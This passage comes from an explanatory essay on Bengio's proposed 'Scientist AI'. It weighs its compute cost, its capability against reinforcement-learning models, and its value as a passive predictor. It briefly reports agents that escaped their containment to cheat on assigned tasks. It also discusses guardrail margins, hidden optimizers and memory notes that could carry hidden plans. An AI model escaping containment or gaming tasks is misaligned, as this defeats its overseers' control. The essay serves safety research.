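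Choosing better proposals removes most of this computation. The Explainer could propose the second drug in half of the samples, although only 1% of users take it. To correct for this, the system multiplies the risk in those samples by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each sample then yields either 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 or zero. The average is still 0.001, but about 11 samples are now enough.

| Method | Samples for a 30% error | Tokens, at 300 per sample |
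|---|---|---|
| Counting injuries | 11,100 | 3.3 million |
| Averaging the risk | 1,100 | 330,000 |
| Averaging the risk, with the second drug in half the samples | 11 | 3,300 |

Statisticians call the correction importance sampling. *RAVR* (2025) describes a method for training reasoning models that uses the same identity and draws reasoning paths from a model that has been shown the correct answer. The ideal proposal for a rare harm would similarly draw possible causes in proportion to their probability given that the injury had happened. By Bayes' rule, every weighted sample would then equal the exact probability of the harm, so one sample would be enough. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing the answer, but developers can train an Explainer to approximate it.

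The savings depend on the Explainer proposing the ways the harm can happen. If it never proposes the second drug, every sample may show zero risk, and because the samples agree, the user will have no sign that the estimate is too low. The correction also needs the probability that a user takes the drug, which the Predictor has to supply. If the Predictor returns 0.002 instead of 0.01, the final estimate will be five times too low, however many samples the system draws.

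A well-trained Predictor might return 0.001 in a single pass, without sampling. Developers would need the slow method to check that number, or to replace it if they had reason to distrust it.

### Lessons from Bayesian neural networks

Researchers have measured how much computation Bayesian methods need in neural networks, though mostly for a different kind of average. In a Bayesian neural network, the uncertainty is about the network's own weights. The method averages the predictions of many networks instead of using one, sampling them according to how probable their weights are given the data.

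In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) drew these samples as accurately as they could, using 512 of Google's TPU chips and a method not meant to be practical. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, whereas ordinary training of such small networks takes a few hundred at most. Averaging the samples' predictions gave better results than a single conventionally trained network or an ensemble of several. But the average did surprisingly badly when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

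A year earlier, *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), by Wenzel and colleagues, had reported that their Bayesian average predicted systematically less well than a single ordinary network. Predictions improved with a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the best-fitting weights more strongly than Bayes' rule allows. They questioned whether better approximations would be useful if the exact posterior was poor. Izmailov and colleagues found little need for cold posteriors and attributed the effect mainly to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that data augmentation does not explain the effect in every model and that a complete explanation is still missing.

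The Scientist AI would not need this kind of sampling, because it uses one network and averages over statements about the world. The 512 chips are therefore little guide to how much computation it would need to run. The dispute over accuracy is more relevant, because it shows that a closer approximation to the posterior may not help if the prior or the treatment of the data is wrong. The contextualization pipeline would also constantly have to decide how much evidence a repeated press release provides, which is rather like deciding how much an altered copy of an image provides.

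Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, tested something much closer to the slow mode in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023). They treated a chain of reasoning as a latent variable and trained a language model to write each chain with probability proportional to how well it connects a question to its answer. Their training method, the generative flow network (GFlowNet), is technically a form of reinforcement learning, but it seems compatible with consequence invariance because its reward is a probability computed by a language model, not an event in the world.

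Hu and colleagues used GFlowNet training to teach a model with 6 billion weights to classify sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. The model wrote ten chains of reasoning for each sentence and took a majority vote. With only ten labelled training examples, it scored 71.4%, against 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 examples, it scored 87.7% against 89.7%, so the ten chains no longer improved accuracy. The gains were larger in arithmetic with a calculator. On sums with five numbers, longer than any in training, the GFlowNet model got 40.7% right and the fine-tuned model got 12.8%.

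These tasks are small. Hu and colleagues also say their method improves a model's inference but not its knowledge, so it does not address miscalibration. That is a serious limit for a system whose main output is a calibrated probability.

Later work also tries to avoid brute-force sampling. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) trains an image-reading model to sample useful rationales directly, which avoids the computation MCMC requires. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) calls plain Monte Carlo estimation "computationally prohibitive" while a language model is writing an answer, and uses the model's own probabilities as an estimate that takes less computation.

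### Comparison with today's reasoning models

Today's reasoning models also write long chains before they answer, so comparing the slow mode with a single pass would be unfair. Potash provides a better comparison. He asked seven current models for probabilities that he could calculate exactly, in problems like the one about the textile plant. In separate calls, he asked each model for the direct answer, the probability of each latent possibility, and the answer given each possibility. He then compared the model's direct answer with the one he got by combining its other answers.

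| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Cost per answer (US cents) | Average gap between the two routes (log-odds) | Share of cases where combining was closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 400 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 500 | 1.1 | 0.12 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16,900 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 7,200 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,400 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 49% |
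| GLM 5.3 | 6,700 | 3.4 | 0.26 | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,100 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 44% |

The cost per answer is the price of each run divided by its number of prompts, and the Claude, GPT and Gemini runs were discounted by half. The slow mode's illustrative 9,600 tokens fall within the range that commercial models already use for one probability, so its token use would be high but not unusual. The two most coherent models, however, used only about a twentieth as many tokens.

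The slow route of combining the parts came closer to the truth less than half the time for every model. It reduced the average error for only three of the seven models, and by at most 0.07 in log-odds. When Potash put the same question in three wordings, the answers to the wording that drew the longest reasoning were no more coherent than the others. In four models, part of the inconsistency persisted across wordings, so averaging repeated answers would not remove that part.

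The comparison between routes was more useful as a warning. When a model's two answers differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, its direct answer was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they nearly agreed. A scaffold could therefore make a few fast queries first and run the 32 chains only if the results disagreed. If one question in ten failed the check, average use would fall from 9,600 tokens per question to about 960, plus the tokens for the fast queries. The check would miss errors that both routes shared.

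LawZero's objective is meant to train the consistency that Potash tested, but none of the seven models had that training. Potash also chose the latent variables himself, so the experiment does not measure what a good Explainer would add. The comparison used only 95 items. Even with these limits, it provides no evidence that breaking a question into latent statements by itself improves a capable model's answers.

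Reasoning did improve the answers in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). On a problem with a known exact posterior, Gemma-4-31B-it without reasoning picked the most probable hypothesis but assigned the wrong probabilities. With reasoning, it recovered the posterior exactly, then used many more tokens rechecking it. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program to do the sampling and came close to the ideal answer. A computer can run a million simple simulations for much less than the price of 9,600 tokens, so a scaffold could avoid much of the cost whenever the system can express a problem as code.

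However, the slow mode uses 9,600 tokens to produce one number, while a reasoning model may write a finished program with that many. Comparing 20 possible diagnoses would take 192,000 tokens unless the system reused the same chains for all of them, and planning a series of actions would take even more queries. Short chains also cannot replace a long argument, because each step in a 9,600-token proof can build on the one before, while 32 separate chains of 300 tokens each have to start from the beginning.

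### Does more computation make it safer and more accurate?

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that more computing power makes a Scientist AI safer and "reliably improves accuracy". They argue that more computation brings the network closer to the Bayesian posterior. They cite evidence that current AI systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation.

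The 2026 paper is more cautious. It claims that the error shrinks in the limit of unlimited data and computation, but says that the error rate "need not decrease monotonically" before then. More computation could therefore make some answers worse. The 2025 paper's account of scientific theories suggests how. Quantum physics is more general than chemistry, but a system with little computation predicts the behavior of large molecules poorly with it, so it relies on chemical rules instead. With somewhat more computation, the system might give more weight to the quantum equations before it could use them well.

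Computation spent on answers has a lower ceiling than computation spent on training. Suppose that the individual samples vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the Predictor and Explainer together have a fixed bias of 0.05. The typical error is then

√(0.2²/K + 0.05²).

The error is 0.061 with 32 chains and 0.053 with 128, so quadrupling the computation reduces it by 13%. No number of chains can bring the error below 0.05, because that much of it is bias, which only better training can reduce.

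Even a perfectly trained Predictor would only match the posterior, which can itself be wrong. According to the 2025 paper, computation, not data, limits how far the network can improve, because the world model can generate as many synthetic examples as the available computation allows. More synthetic examples can bring the network closer to the posterior, but they contain no new evidence about whether valerian works. The results on shifted data from Izmailov and colleagues are a reason for caution, although they concern a different kind of posterior. A system that judges new dangers will often face situations unlike its training data.

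Whether more computation also improves safety depends partly on how the scaffold uses it. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to leave a margin for approximation error. If the guardrail should block anything with a probability of harm above 1%, and the estimate could be off by 0.4 percentage points, the scaffold would block everything above 0.6%. More computation could reduce the error to 0.1 points and raise the cut-off to 0.9%, so that the system refused fewer harmless requests with the same protection. But setting the margin correctly requires knowing the size of the error, including any bias that the samples do not reveal. If extra chains made the samples agree more closely while the bias stayed the same, a scaffold that set its margin by their agreement would block fewer dangerous requests. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this error to future work, so developers cannot yet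 calculate how much computation a given margin requires.

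## Would it be less capable than a model trained by reinforcement learning?

Much of the recent progress in AI reasoning and agents comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that a Scientist AI leaves out. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on a small scale by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, on competition mathematics. On 120 problems from the AIME, a contest for strong American school students, the share of attempts with the right answer rose from 10% to 19%.

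The training used a standard method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The training update then makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model learns only from the results of its own attempts, without being shown how to solve the problems.

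### Which rewards the design excludes

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he once showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil." The formal rule, consequence invariance, is narrower than that claim. Bengio and colleagues write that it covers the "realized, predicted, or desired" consequences of deploying a Predictor's answers. The word "predicted" seems to rule out practice in a simulated world too, if the reward depends on what happens there.

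The rule clearly excludes two of Bengio's three uses of reinforcement learning: rewards for completing tasks with tools or people, and rewards for approval. For example, if a model is rewarded whenever a customer accepts its offer, training selects for an effect on the customer. Leaving out rewards for approval probably reduces reasoning ability only slightly, since they mostly shape how a model talks to people. Leaving out rewards for completing tasks is a bigger loss, because they train agents.

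Rewards for checkable answers are different because a proof's validity depends only on the proof, not on whether anyone reads it. Proofs and program outputs also enter the Scientist AI's dataset as facts, so the Predictor can train on the same mathematics problems as an ordinary reasoning model.

Scientist AI cannot use the usual reward, because its training objective must score the Bayesian posterior above every other answer. Suppose the evidence makes a conjecture 70% likely. A model that gets one point for each correct verdict would average 0.7 points by always answering "true", but only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 by answering "true" 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty. A scoring rule that heavily penalizes confident errors avoids this, and training with such a rule on verified facts is ordinary supervised learning.

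Rewards for reasoning fit better in the Explainer, which has to generate text. As in Hu and colleagues' GFlowNet experiments, training could reward the Explainer for proof steps that raise the Predictor's probability for a theorem already known to be true. Bengio and colleagues allow something similar for tools. A learned component may choose which tools to call if success is defined as lower training error rather than an effect in the world. The design could therefore keep much of what reinforcement learning offers in mathematics.

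Programming agents are the hardest case to classify. An agent may make hundreds of edits to a program inside a sealed test environment and earn a reward if the program passes its tests at the end. The result is as checkable as a proof, and the training is meant to affect nobody outside. But Bengio and colleagues write that their safety argument does not cover training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions. The Predictor could learn from recordings of such sessions but could not practise in them. There is some reason for this restriction, since a sealed environment with a checkable goal is not always harmless. In his September 2026 post on misbehaving agents, Bengio describes systems that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks.

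### Bengio's case for equal or greater capability

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable at equal data and compute mainly because it would reason better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a chain of reasoning can contain a false step and still earn the full reward if the final answer is right. In a Scientist AI, the Predictor would assign each step its own probability. If it gives the first step a probability of 0.9, and the second step 0.99 when the first is true, the second must have a probability of at least 0.89. If the network gives 0.5 when asked about the second step directly, its probabilities are inconsistent, and training penalizes the inconsistency. Bengio compares this approach to breaking a mathematical proof into steps that somebody can check.

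The evidence so far is mixed. GFlowNet training improved small models on arithmetic, but Potash's decomposition did not generally help current models. Training for consistency, which those models lacked, could still make the decomposition helpful. It would not guarantee accuracy, because a network's predictions can be consistent with one another and still be false.

Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that models which use the causal structure of the world cope better with situations unlike their training data, because the surface of the data changes while the underlying mechanisms stay the same. For example, suppose a drug halves the death rate, from 20% to 10% in severe cases and from 2% to 1% in mild ones. Severe and mild cases are equally common at a hospital, but doctors there give the drug to 90% of severe patients and only 10% of mild ones. The hospital will record deaths among 9.1% of treated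 patients and 3.8% of untreated ones.

A model that learned only this pattern would predict that 9.1% of patients would die if the hospital began treating everybody. A model that had learned how the drug and the severity of the illness each affect survival would predict 5.5%, which is correct. The Scientist AI design encourages the second kind of model by including questions about interventions in training and by requiring predictions about the future to reuse the mechanisms that explain past data.

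Bengio says good scientific evidence, some of it from his own research, links causal knowledge to robustness. The 2026 paper offers no experimental support for the further claim that the Scientist AI objective will lead a large network to find the right causes. To find them in the hospital example, the network needs some record of how ill each patient was. Even with good records, two causal models can fit the same data equally well, and the Predictor should then divide its belief between them. An ordinary language model is also trained on medical textbooks that explain why sicker patients get more treatment, so it does not have to rely on the statistical pattern alone. Bengio and colleagues describe the Predictor's fast answers as potentially "brittle out of distribution", so any advantage in new situations may depend on the slow mode.

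Rob Wiblin pointed out in the interview that a year or two earlier, models with enormous knowledge still struggled to navigate a web page, and developers had to do a lot of extra training to make them useful. Bengio replied that a Scientist AI could learn such skills from trajectories, which are records of what an agent did and what happened next. From these, it would learn how likely each action is to achieve a given goal. The records could come from any agent, including people and other companies' systems, whereas GRPO relies on new attempts by the model being trained.

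Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, provides some evidence for this. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-weight mathematics model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. With the same number of attempts, it solved clearly more problems than it had before distillation, so written records can pass on abilities without rewarding the model that learns from them.

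The comparison is limited because the student learned by imitation, which the Scientist AI is designed to avoid, and because the records contained mathematics, not clicks on web pages. The records also came from DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained by reinforcement learning. A Scientist AI that learned mainly from such records might depend on other companies to keep using the training method that Bengio wants to replace.

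Wiblin was sceptical of the overall claim because companies would presumably invest in a method that produced more capable models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The companies' lack of interest is therefore weak evidence against his claim, but he has no results directly comparing the two approaches.

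### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. A base model, which is a model before this stage, is the closest existing thing to a system trained without rewards. If the base model can already solve most of the problems the trained model solves, a Scientist AI gives up less capability by not using reinforcement learning.

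Yue and colleagues tested this by giving both kinds of model many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128). If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but pass@128 rises only from 92% to almost 100%.

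One study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. In one training run, the average success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base model also already assigned fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

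A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could inflate such results. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these in a set of school mathematics problems, and 24 of the 25 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. Their programming results are less relevant to a Scientist AI because neither starting model had only been pretrained. One had already been trained to follow instructions, and the other had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

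A base model's ability to solve a problem is of little use if it takes 128 attempts to get a correct answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposes a method called power sampling to get better answers from the base model without more training. It raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model gives one solution a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, the probability of the first rises to about 0.61.

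Developers often use a similar method called low-temperature sampling, which works one word at a time and does not look ahead. If the two weaker solutions begin with the same word, that word has a combined probability of 0.6, and low-temperature sampling at the same strength would reach the best solution only 16% of the time. Power sampling avoids this by using a form of MCMC that repeatedly rewrites a solution from a random point and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions.

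On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a 7-billion-weight base model scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling, and 78.5% after training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning but used 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Low-temperature sampling achieved 67% of the gain, scoring 69.0%, without power sampling's repeated rewriting. Power sampling did slightly better than GRPO in programming, but the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. For another model, the programming comparison was hardly fair because GRPO training had reduced its score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

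Later methods reduce the delay. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidate solutions in parallel and runs 7 to 40 times faster than the original method with comparable accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting where the model is most uncertain and reports speedups of up to 12.6 times. A faster method does not always use less computation, because parallel candidates still take up processors.

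### Harder problems change the picture

Zhang and colleagues repeated the power-sampling experiment in October 2026 with harder problems and their own GRPO training. On MATH500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO in three models. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's 87% arises because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from a base model that already sampled at a fairly low temperature. Measured from low-temperature sampling, Karan and Du's figure would be 61%, so the choice of models and training must also matter. On the AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain. It also made long solutions less stable, raising the share without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

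They then built a hybrid in which the base model and the trained model both read the solution so far. The base model writes the next token unless the two disagree about the best choice, in which case the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. They disagree at about 4% of positions. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the AIME problems. It needs the trained model at every step, so it cannot replace the training, but it shows that most of the gain comes from a few hundred choices in each solution.

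A larger run with the 4-billion-weight models shows the share of AIME problems that each solved at least once:

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model needs about four attempts to match one by the trained model, but it catches up when each model gets 256, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The hybrid beats the trained model at 256 attempts, so the trained model's choices are useful for more than repeating what it already does well. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning created new ways of reasoning. The hybrid's lead over the base model is uncertain, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 10.7 points.

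Copying the trained model's visible habits worked much less well. The trained model starts every solution with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also writes "Wait" about six times per solution, usually before checking something. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, its success rate fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned through reinforcement learning when a check was worth making. In a Scientist AI, a scaffold that triggers checks by fixed rules might also interrupt good reasoning. An Explainer that learns where to look for gaps might do better.

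Other researchers argue that longer or better-organized training extends what a model can solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues make this claim for prolonged reinforcement learning in *ProRL* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes it for training that presents problems in a planned order. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can solve. They found that increasing the attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but not enough to overtake the base model.

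The dispute is still open, and experiments on small models cannot settle it for the largest ones. Zhang and colleagues used their model from training step 460, and frontier companies train far larger models on a much wider range of tasks. Bengio himself writes that a larger model trained for longer is better at searching for actions that achieve its goals. If he is right, the capability a Scientist AI gives up could grow as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

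### Using the Predictor to choose among attempts

A base model given many attempts looks good in these tests partly because the researchers already have the answers. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs to know which attempt is right. The user can choose the most common answer, but in Zhang and colleagues' data, the base model scored only 16.7% this way with 16 attempts, while the trained model scored 19.3% with one.

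A Predictor might do better, because it is designed to estimate whether statements are true. A scaffold could have a language model write 64 solutions to each problem, then use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to be correct. If the Predictor always picked out a correct solution when there was one, the scaffold would solve 43% of the AIME problems using the small base model, more than twice the trained model's score with one attempt. It would generate about 32 times as many tokens as that single attempt, since the base model's solutions average 3,248 tokens and the trained model's average 6,504.

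The Predictor's judgments would have to be very accurate. If the base model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, 64 attempts will produce on average about 1.3 correct solutions and 62.7 wrong ones. If the Predictor accepts 90% of the correct solutions and only 2% of the wrong ones, it will accept about 1.2 correct solutions and 1.3 wrong ones. More than half of the accepted solutions would be wrong, even though the Predictor judged almost every attempt correctly.

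In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer by verifying a formal proof or running a test. An ordinary model can use the same checks, so the Predictor adds less in those fields. Its advantage would be greatest where no such check exists and the answer depends on good judgment, as in choosing between medical explanations or research plans. But its judgment is also hardest to evaluate in those subjects.

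The Predictor would also need another component to write the attempts. The Explainer could write proof steps, or a scaffold could have an ordinary language model write attempts and use the Predictor to choose among them. The scaffold could even use a model trained by reinforcement learning, which would recover that model's capability but also bring back an untrusted component.

The experiment with the hybrid suggests a way to use fewer queries. The hybrid's solutions average 6,217 tokens, of which the trained model chose about 250. Zhang and colleagues found that the base model's uncertainty helps to locate the places where reinforcement learning changes its choices most. A scaffold could query the Predictor only at those places and ask which continuation is more likely to lead to a correct solution. With two options at each place, that would take about 500 queries per solution. The fast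 mode could perhaps do this with a reasonable amount of compute, but the slow mode, at an illustrative 9,600 tokens per query, would use 4.8 million tokens. The method would also work only if the Predictor could tell a good continuation from a bad one halfway through a solution. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice at this, because its training depends on how its own unfinished solutions turn out.

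### Long tasks with many steps

The comparison between a base model and a Predictor is weakest for long tasks. A solution to an AIME problem is a single piece of text, a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one, and nothing outside the model responds while it writes. An agent that books travel or repairs a large program has to react to replies and error messages, and its early mistakes affect what it can do later. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may explain why the reinforcement learning they studied produced so little that was new.

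In a long task, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can have the same effect as giving it a new ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the task with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about once in 70,000 attempts. Even with 256 attempts, it has less than a 0.4% chance of succeeding once. If reinforcement learning raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will complete the task 61% of the time.

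Checking each step would help a great deal. If the model could undo and retry any bad step, and a perfect judge caught every one, it would always finish. A Predictor could serve as the judge, but it would make some errors. If it approves every good step and one bad step in 20, then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 98.8% of the approved steps are good, and the model finishes all 50 correctly only 54% of the time. That is close to the result of reinforcement learning in the example, but it assumes that mistakes are reversible and that somebody can recognize them at once. A sent email can't be undone, and a poor design choice in a program often can't be recognized until later.

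Learning from recorded trajectories has a related weakness. The records show the situations that other agents got into, including the consequences of their mistakes, but a new system will make different mistakes. If each step has a 3% chance of taking it into a situation the records don't cover, this will happen at least once in 78% of 50-step tasks, and the records may contain little about how to recover. Reinforcement learning addresses this by having the model practise from the situations its own errors create. Under Bengio's causal argument, a system that understands why a program crashed could also work out a repair that no record contains. The published evidence does not show how often a Predictor could do this.

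Scientist AI could still learn from practice, though more slowly, because records of a deployed system's failures can be added to the data for the next training run. A model in reinforcement learning gets such feedback after every batch of attempts.

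## Can a system that never acts learn as much?

An agent that acts gets feedback on its mistakes and can choose what to look at next, whereas a system that only answers questions has to learn from whatever data it is given. This objection to passive AI is older than the Scientist AI proposal.

### The argument that tools lose to agents

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one. He called such a system a tool, whereas an agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that agents would win commercially because people usually want a task done, not just advice on how to do it. Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent because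 choosing their own actions lets them choose what to learn from.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a drug starts to work at some dose between 0 and 1 gram, and researchers need to find that dose to within a milligram. If they test random doses, they will need on the order of 1,000 tests. If they choose each dose after seeing the last result, they can start at half a gram and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Similarly, in theoretical results that Gwern cites, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

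Existing data also has gaps. People avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records seldom show what happens after one. A collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain any successful grips. Gwern gives AlphaGo as an example of an agent that filled such gaps. The program first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go. It then played against itself, reached positions that no human game contained, and improved from professional to superhuman strength.

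Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true of ideal systems, but a real agent must first learn when acting is not worthwhile. Gwern concedes that agents can need far more computation in training, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". One reason is that an agent told only whether a long task succeeded gets at most one bit of information from it, while a language model gets a correction from nearly every word of its training text.

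Much of what Gwern counts as action would be compatible with the Scientist AI design, including selecting which parts of an input to attend to and adjusting how long to work on a hard question. Every transformer does the first, and neither requires rewarding the network for its effects in the world. The agent's remaining advantage is in obtaining new data.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed getting useful work from models that only predict. They argued that any competent predictor must manage its own time and attention, so agents need not be better at this. A predictor can't model the entire world to forecast tomorrow's posts on an internet forum, so it has to concentrate on what matters. But a predictor that plans its own computation contains an optimizer, and developers then have to make sure the optimizer targets only the prediction. Bengio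 and colleagues also list a hidden optimizer in the weights as a remaining concern for Scientist AI.

Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about written reasoning. A model that reasons in text has to divide each question into parts that are easy for it, but a model that predicts human reasoning would divide the question into parts that are easy for a person, which may be different. This is less of a problem for the Explainer in a Scientist AI, because training favours latent statements that help the Predictor, whether or not a person would have thought of them.

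### Letting something else act

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues answer the general objection by separating the component that predicts from whatever acts. The scaffold can search the web, query a database or run a simulation, and people can do experiments. The Predictor only receives the results. In the dose example, a few lines of ordinary code could choose the midpoint each time and save as many tests as an agent would.

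The paper allows such a tool call only if it reduces the error in the answer to the current question. The result may enter the Predictor only as context for a query, and any new document must first go through contextualization. Training must not teach the Predictor to use its calls to steer the world. For the valerian question, the scaffold could therefore retrieve a new trial, but it could not order the tablets for the user, because that would not improve the answer.

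Contextualization increases the number of tokens that research uses. If an ordinary agent finds 20 pages of 1,000 tokens each, it reads 20,000 tokens. In a Scientist AI, one model would read those pages and write a labelled version, which might be 25% longer, or 25,000 tokens. The Predictor would then read that version. The total would be 70,000 tokens, or 3.5 times as many. Software could label some sources without a model, which would reduce the difference.

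When people carry out the actions, they also limit the speed. Gwern makes this point with Amdahl's law from computing. If a person accounts for half the time in each cycle, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. An hour of human review adds little to a three-week laboratory test but greatly slows programming, where a test takes seconds. A scaffold that acts without approval avoids the delay, but its code and the guardrail must then catch whatever the person would have caught.

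### How predictions can choose an experiment

Picking the midpoint works only in very simple problems. In general, a scaffold can choose experiments by their expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true.

Suppose the leaves on a crop turn yellow, and the cause is equally likely to be a fungus or a lack of iron. Farmers could spray a fungicide. The Predictor estimates that the leaves would recover with probability 0.9 if the cause is a fungus and 0.1 if it is a lack of iron. They could instead move the plants to drier soil, where the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no result with probability p, measured in bits, is

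H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The gain is the uncertainty about the result before anyone knows the cause, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if they did. In both experiments the overall probability of recovery is 0.5, so the first term is 1 bit:

fungicide: 1 − H(0.9) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

drier soil: 1 − H(0.6) = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 bits.

If the leaves recover after spraying, the probability of a fungus rises from 50% to 90%. If they recover in drier soil, it rises only to 60%. Farmers would have to repeat the soil experiment about 30 times to learn as much as from one spraying. Repeating the soil experiment could still be the better choice if each test cost US$1,000 and spraying cost US$100,000, so the scaffold also has to account for price.

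The choice took four queries to the Predictor and some arithmetic, and didn't require a network trained to pursue a goal. The number of queries grows quickly with more options. Comparing 1,000 experiments under 50 theories would take 50,000 queries, or about US$4,800 in the slow mode at the illustrative 9,600 tokens per query and US$10 per million tokens.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed training a network to estimate the gain directly. The system would draw an experiment, a theory and a simulated result, then divide the result's probability under that theory by its average probability across theories and record the logarithm. If the theory is that a fungus is the cause, recovery after spraying scores log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 and no recovery scores log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, these scores average 0.53, the same gain as before. A second network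 would then learn to propose experiments with high estimated gains.

This second network is the most agent-like part of the 2025 design, since training rewards it for choosing actions, although the system computes the reward itself. A harmful experiment, such as exposing thousands of people to a disease, could still be very informative, so Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail to screen the experiments it proposes. They also want to exclude plans that gain information by tampering with its sources.

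Expected information gain is calculated only over the theories on the list. If the leaves are turning yellow because of a virus that isn't on the list, the farmers may learn very little from spraying, despite the calculated gain of 0.53 bits. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, and suggest starting with every theory that scientists have already proposed. That would keep known explanations from being neglected, but the system would still need a way to find new ones.

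### Memory and new evidence

The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it answers a repeated query the same way, whatever happened in between. This is meant to prevent a hidden plan from carrying over from one query to the next.

The loss in capability is small if the scaffold keeps notes and includes them in each query, but rereading the notes takes computation. In a project of 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the Predictor would read about 5 million tokens in total, although the notes contain only 100,000. Agents built on ordinary language models also reread their notes, because those models start each call without memory. Developers can reduce this computation for both kinds of system, without changing the answers, by saving the intermediate results of processing a text.

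However, the notes bring back much of what the rule was meant to remove, because they feed each result into the next query. Bengio and colleagues treated this loop as a hazard in 2025. People can at least read the notes, but a long project can produce more than anybody will read, and a harmless-looking note might still influence later answers.

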